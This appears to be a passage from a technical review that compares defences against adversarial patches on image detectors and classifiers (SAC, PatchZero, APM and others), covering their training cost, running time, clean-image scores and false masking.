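| Detector, per attack step in one epoch | 10.7 | 4.0 |

By these figures, the detector took 39 times as long to train as SAC on COCO and 28 times as long on xView. Much of the gap comes from the detector's ten epochs. Per epoch, the detector took only four times as long on COCO and three times as long on xView, because SAC's inner attack runs for 200 steps and the detector's for 30. Per attack step, the detector took 27 and 20 times as long, because SAC's U-Net is much smaller than Faster R-CNN.

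All of these ratios are rough because the times are approximate, the segmenter trains on 500×500 crops while the detector may use larger images, and an epoch may not include the same number of attacked images in both cases. Liu and colleagues also stopped training the detector at ten epochs because they didn't have the resources to continue, so the 3,200 GPU-hours don't cover full training.

SAC's three hours of pre-training don't include the attacks on Faster R-CNN that produced the 55,000 fixed images. If those attacks ran for 200 steps, as in the tests, they took 11 million gradient calculations through the detector. One adversarial epoch of the detector takes 2.5 to 3.6 million, since COCO has about 80,000 or 117,000 training images depending on the release. At the same speed as that adversarial training, the fixed patches would have taken roughly 1,000 to 1,400 GPU-hours.

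The adversarially trained detector would then take two to three times as much effort as SAC, not 39 times. The self-adversarial epoch would also be a small part of SAC's total effort. However, a developer can reuse the fixed patches for later segmenters and would then only need to train them.

A pipeline attack would have to go through both networks, which by the same figures would take about 11 GPU-hours per step. With 200 steps, one epoch on COCO would take about 2,200 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for the mask-loss attack.

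### How the cost grows with the number of attack steps

*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* gives the usual rule that *k* attack steps multiply the computation needed for training by *k* + 1. Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more. Gu and colleagues put the slowdown for classifiers at 3 to 30 times and expect a larger one for segmentation, where an attack can need more than 100 steps to succeed.

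For SAC, the rule predicts a factor of 201, but the actual factor seems to be smaller. Pre-training took about 0.6 GPU-hours per epoch of 50,000 images. If the self-adversarial epoch covered 117,000 images, it took about 57 times as long per image as pre-training. One likely reason is that loading and cropping an image takes the same time however many attack steps follow, and with such a small network this is a large share of the total time.

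The rule should be more accurate for APM, whose inner attack goes through a full detector. With *N* = 10, APM took three days to train on COCO. With the same number of weight updates, *N* = 30 would take about eight and a half days and *N* = 200 about 55. Chiang and colleagues warn that a larger *N* makes the method less suitable for large-scale applications. Their results on INRIA also give little reason to increase *N*, because APM trained with more steps was no more robust and had a lower clean score.

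Nobody seems to have tested SAC with fewer steps. Using 20 larger steps might reduce the self-adversarial epoch on COCO from 80 GPU-hours to around 10. This would be worth trying because the time saved could be used for more self-adversarial epochs.

### Why APM is slower on COCO and faster on INRIA

Chiang and colleagues measured training times on a single Tesla V100 GPU. On COCO, APM took three days, while adversarial training of the detector took 5 hours 40 minutes. On INRIA, APM was faster, taking 15 minutes compared with 33 for the detector.

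They give two reasons for the COCO result. MaskNet trains from scratch, and adversarial training tends to stop early when it starts from a pre-trained detector. For INRIA, they conclude that learning to mask patches is more efficient than learning to fix the detector.

The reversal must come from a difference in the number of weight updates. Training from scratch can't explain it, because MaskNet starts from random weights on INRIA too. The time per step can't explain it either, because APM's steps go through MaskNet as well as the detector and should always be slower.

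A rough calculation supports this. One epoch takes 80,000 × 11 = 880,000 gradient calculations on COCO, about 46 times as many as the 614 × 31 ≈ 19,000 on INRIA. APM's training time is 288 times longer on COCO, so if every calculation took equally long, it went through the COCO data about six times as often as the INRIA data. The adversarially trained detector's time is ten times longer on COCO, so on the same assumption it went through the COCO data less than a quarter as often as the INRIA data.

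Early stopping on COCO therefore seems to explain most of the reversal. It also makes the detector's training time of 5 hours 40 minutes look shorter than it should, because training may have stopped before the detector reached its full robustness. After a 30-step attack, the detector scored about five points below APM. The INRIA result is weak evidence that masking is easier to learn in general.

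APM's 72 GPU-hours on COCO are close to SAC's 83, although the V100 is a faster GPU. APM needs no fixed patches, so it may take less effort than SAC for a developer starting from scratch.

### Cheaper patches and better starting points

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, try to make patches for adversarial training with less computation. The conventional method optimises one universal patch over all the attacker's images, in this case 23,453. IPG instead draws a random sample of about 550 images, optimises the patch on those for 200 epochs, saves it, and continues from that patch with a new sample.

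On one RTX 4090 GPU, the conventional method took 49.4 hours to make one patch, and IPG took 112.6 hours to make 25, which is about eleven times as many per hour. IPG's patches were slightly weaker, with an attack success rate of 60.0% against 66.9% for the conventional method. With samples of 250 images, IPG's time for 25 patches fell to 52.3 hours and its success rate to 57.9%.

Lee and colleagues then trained the detector YOLOv5 on an equal mix of clean images and images with 50 IPG patches. The success rate of these patches fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. But when they optimised new patches against the retrained detector, the success rate was 58.8%, almost as high as before training. They didn't use a segmenter, but the result illustrates why training on a fixed set of patches, even a varied one, isn't enough.

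IPG therefore can't replace the inner attack. It wouldn't make SAC's inner attack faster either, since SAC already produces a patch in about three seconds by attacking a small network on one image. IPG would be more useful for pre-training, because SAC does badly against universal patches. A set of 94, the number in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, would take about 420 GPU-hours at 4.5 hours each. That is less than the estimate for SAC's 55,000 tailored patches, although the 4.5-hour figure is for a newer GPU.

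Another way to save time is to begin with weights that are already robust. Croce and colleagues train ordinary segmentation networks against faint changes to the whole image, starting from an ImageNet classifier that others have already trained adversarially. On PASCAL VOC, with two attack steps and 50 epochs, a network labelled 86.7% of pixels correctly under attack when it started from the robust classifier, compared with 2.6% when it started from an ordinary one. With the ordinary classifier, it needed 300 epochs, six times as many, to reach 86.5%. On ADE20K, a harder dataset, the robust start was about four times faster.

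PatchZero could easily use this method, since its segmenter already starts from ImageNet weights. SAC and APM use U-Nets, which would need a new design first. The benefit to any of them is uncertain, because Wu and colleagues found that training against faint whole-image changes gives a classifier little protection against patches. Robust weights might still be a better starting point than ordinary ones.

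A stronger inner attack can also save time by making each step more effective. Gu and colleagues report that SegPGD gives a more robust segmentation network than PGD for the same training effort. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* also reports better robustness from a stronger training attack, though whether it saves time depends on how long each step takes.

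### Running time

The segmenter also has to process every image after deployment. Xu and colleagues report no training time for PatchZero, but they measured how long it takes to classify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images on one RTX 2080 Ti. The classifier took 8 minutes alone (9.6 milliseconds per image) and 12 minutes with PatchZero (14.4 milliseconds per image). PatchZero also raised GPU memory use from 1.96 to 3.33 GB. PatchCleanser, a defence with formal guarantees that classifies each image under many different masks, took 758 minutes.

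In the benchmark, Zheng and colleagues measured 44 milliseconds per image for SAC and 71 for NutNet, both fast enough for many real-time uses.

APM's times are harder to interpret. On COCO, it took 204 milliseconds per image, while the adversarially trained detector took 3,021 even though it has no MaskNet. Chiang and colleagues found that 2,338 of those milliseconds went to removing overlapping boxes, because adversarial training had made the detector produce far more of them. On INRIA, APM took 24 milliseconds and the adversarially trained detector took 29. The paper reports no time for the undefended detector, so MaskNet's share of APM's time is unknown.

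### Scores on clean images

False masking can do harm with or without an attack. A segmenter may mask part of an image that has no patch, or a patch may cause it to mask another part of the image. Even a correct mask removes whatever the attacker left intact underneath it. Most of the published evidence concerns clean images. The table lists those scores, using accuracy for ImageNet, RESISC-45 and UCF101, and average precision for the rest.

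| Defence and test | Undefended | With segmenter | Adversarial training, no segmenter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAC, COCO | 49.0 | 49.0 | 40.2 |
| SAC, COCO with SSD | 44.5 | 44.4 | – |
| SAC, xView | 27.2 | 27.2 | 22.2 |
| SAC, benchmark, mean of 11 detectors | 92.70 | 92.70 | – |
| PatchZero, ImageNet | 81.62 | 81.48 | – |
| PatchZero, RESISC-45 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| PatchZero, VOC | 49.2 | 48.4 | 47.7 |
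| PatchZero, UCF101 | 94.55 | 94.55 | – |
| APM, COCO, frozen detector | 52.3 | 52.0 | 51.6 |
| APM, COCO, released detector | 52.3 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| APM, INRIA, frozen detector | 87.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| APM, INRIA, released detector | 87.4 | 87.8 | 88.9 |
| APM, INRIA with RetinaNet, released | 71.1 | 66.4 | – |

SAC and PatchZero lose at most 0.8 points. Adversarial training without a segmenter loses about nine points on COCO in Liu and colleagues' test and nine on RESISC-45, but only 1.5 on VOC, so the advantage of a segmenter varies a lot across datasets.

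In the benchmark, SAC's clean score equals the undefended score to two decimal places on all eleven detectors. These results amount to one test on 1,000 images, because the segmenter doesn't depend on the detector and produced the same masks for each. In that test, SAC masked almost nothing that affected the scores.

SAC's tuning experiments support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues tried 48 settings of the search in shape completion on 200 xView images, and the clean score was always 23.0 or 23.1 mAP. With the most permissive setting, if the segmenter flagged only one pixel, that pixel could blank out a 49×49 square. The score was still 23.1 with that setting, so isolated false pixels must be rare, or the masks they trigger must mostly hide nothing important. This eases the earlier worry that a few stray pixels could trigger a large mask.

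Only Xu and colleagues count falsely masked pixels directly. On clean RESISC-45 images, PatchZero's false-positive rate was 5.05 × 10⁻⁶, an average of about one pixel in every three 256×256 images. At that rate, 1,000 images would contain about 331 falsely masked pixels, which would form a block of only about 18×18 if they all fell in one image.

The false-positive rate on RESISC-45 can't hold for VOC, where the clean score falls by 0.8 points although the detector is unchanged. PatchZero has a separate segmenter for each dataset, and street and household photographs probably contain more objects that look like patches than satellite images do. A false-positive rate on VOC would be more useful, because the clean accuracy on RESISC-45 had already shown no problem there.

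### What APM's clean scores measure

The score on clean images isolates the effect of false masking only when the detector is frozen. If the detector is trained too, its weights change as well as the masks, and the two changes can have opposing or compounding effects on the score.

False masks can't have caused the drop from 71.1 to 66.4 with RetinaNet if MaskNet left clean images unmasked, as Chiang and colleagues found it did in the failed cases. The more likely cause would then be the damage that adversarial training usually does to a detector.

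On INRIA with YOLO, releasing the weights instead hides a loss, because the resulting score of 87.8 looks like an exception. The versions with *N* = 50 and *N* = 80 scored 83.3 and 83.0, and the version trained on both rough and smooth patches scored 82.9. Four of the five versions lost more than four points on clean images.

Patch placement may explain why APM loses so much more on INRIA than on COCO. On INRIA, Chiang and colleagues put a patch on every person the detector found, always in the same position on the body. As written, their algorithm trains only on patched images. If they added no clean images, MaskNet's training data included almost no people without patches, and it may have learned to mask the middle of any person. On COCO, they placed a single patch at a random location, which left most objects uncovered.

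Moving the patches to the bottom of each person's box lowered APM's score under attack from 88.6 to 81.7, which also suggests APM relies partly on the patches' position. The test set has only 288 images, so some of these differences may be noise. Looking at the frozen version's masks on clean INRIA images would show whether this explanation is right.

### Why a segmenter may be too cautious

Training on clean images is the most direct protection against false masks. Clean images make up 30% of the training mix for SAC, set by *λ* in the self-adversarial loop, and half for PatchZero. The background of each patched image works in the same way, because its correct label is also "no patch".

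Together these make "patch" a rare label. For SAC, a 100×100 patch covers 4% of a 500×500 image, and patched images have 70% of the weight, so patch pixels account for 2.8% of the total weight. For any given appearance, a segmenter that minimises cross-entropy on fixed patches outputs the share of that appearance's weight that comes from patches. To pass the 0.5 threshold, an appearance must be about 35 times as common within patches as in the background (97.2 / 2.8). With *λ* = 0.5, the ratio rises to 49.

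Dense noise easily meets that standard, but a picture of a dog doesn't, because COCO contains many real dogs, all labelled as background. This may be one reason SAC missed nearly all of the dog-shaped patches in the benchmark. Self-adversarial training keeps changing the patches, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly, but clean images still discourage masking in the same way.

A perfect clean score is weak evidence of good segmentation, because a network that never masks anything would also get one. SAC's masks are small and overlap little with unfamiliar patches, which suggests that its clean score is partly due to masking few pixels.

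Zheng and colleagues found the opposite tendency in NutNet and LGS, which often mistake background for a patch. NutNet scores 89.4 on clean images, 3.3 points below SAC, but 76.5 on patched ones, 15.7 points above it. Which is better depends on how common attacks are. An average weighted by the number of images of each kind favors NutNet once about 17% of images carry patches. For most cameras the share is surely far lower, but an error during an attack may matter much more than one at other times.

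The trade-off isn't inevitable. NAPGuard scores 92.68 on clean images, nearly matching SAC, and 75.9 on patched ones, nearly matching NutNet. It was trained on a wide range of patches, which suggests that SAC's conservative masking has more to do with its training data than with any need to protect clean images. A clean score for the retrained SAC would help test this, but Zheng and colleagues report only its scores under attack.

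A developer could also measure the trade-off in SAC or PatchZero without retraining, by gradually lowering the 0.5 threshold and recording the clean score and the score under attack at each step. If a threshold of 0.2 caught many more unfamiliar patches and barely lowered the clean score, the current setting would be needlessly strict. The clean images should include things that resemble patches, such as posters, patterned clothing and television screens.

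Freezing the detector protects its score on unmasked images, but it doesn't reduce the number of false masks.

### False masks that a patch provokes

An attacker could also use a patch to make the segmenter blank out a nearby pedestrian. Chiang and colleagues show broadly similar failures in APM. In some attacked images, the mask covered so much of the scene that the detector missed people near the edges. In others, the mask itself caused the detector to report a person who wasn't there. They don't say how often either happened, and they leave the causes to future work.

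Xu and colleagues provide the only measurement. On attacked RESISC-45 images, 99.1% of the pixels that PatchZero masked belonged to the patch. The patches cover about 5,900 pixels, so PatchZero falsely masked roughly 53 pixels per image, about 160 times as many as on clean images. Most of them probably lie along the patch's border, where they would do little harm.

Scene classification is an easy test for false masking, because hiding one small region rarely changes what kind of place a satellite image shows. In object detection, covering a single person is enough to cause an error. The pipeline attacks on all three defences could in principle exploit false masking. The scores under attack already include any damage done this way, but they don't separate it from the damage done by patch pixels that the segmenter missed.

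A direct test of false masking would place a patch beside a person and optimise it only to raise the segmenter's output on that person's pixels. SAC's training gives some protection because its inner attack also benefits from false masks in the background, but shape completion would enlarge any small false mask the attacker achieved. Nobody appears to have run this attack on SAC, PatchZero or APM.

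### What a correct mask covers

The true-mask ceiling separates the loss caused by what the patch covers from the loss caused by the segmenter's errors. The table shows both losses for four of the pipeline attacks that Xu and colleagues ran with PGD.

| Test | Points lost with the true mask | Further points lost to segmentation errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet, 2% patches | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| RESISC-45, 9% patches | 5.1 | 6.6 |
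| VOC, 120×120 patches | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| UCF101, 5% patches | 3.0 | 9.9 |

On VOC and RESISC-45, a little under half of the total loss would remain even with perfect segmentation. When the attacker ignores the segmenter, that share rises to about 80% on VOC. Xu and colleagues describe one common failure in which the patch lands on the main object in the scene.

It's debatable whether the defence causes this loss. Liu and colleagues point out that masking loses no information when the attacker can change the pixels arbitrarily, since the patch has already destroyed the original content. Fainter patches leave some of the original image intact. In the VOC test the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3, so blanking the patch discarded information that a better method might have used. They suggest reconstructing the covered region instead.

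The evidence so far doesn't much favour reconstructing the masked region. Zheng and colleagues compared filling it with black, with grey and with plausible content (inpainting). Black did better than grey, and inpainting helped some defences and hurt others. The choice of filling mattered much less than the choice of defence.
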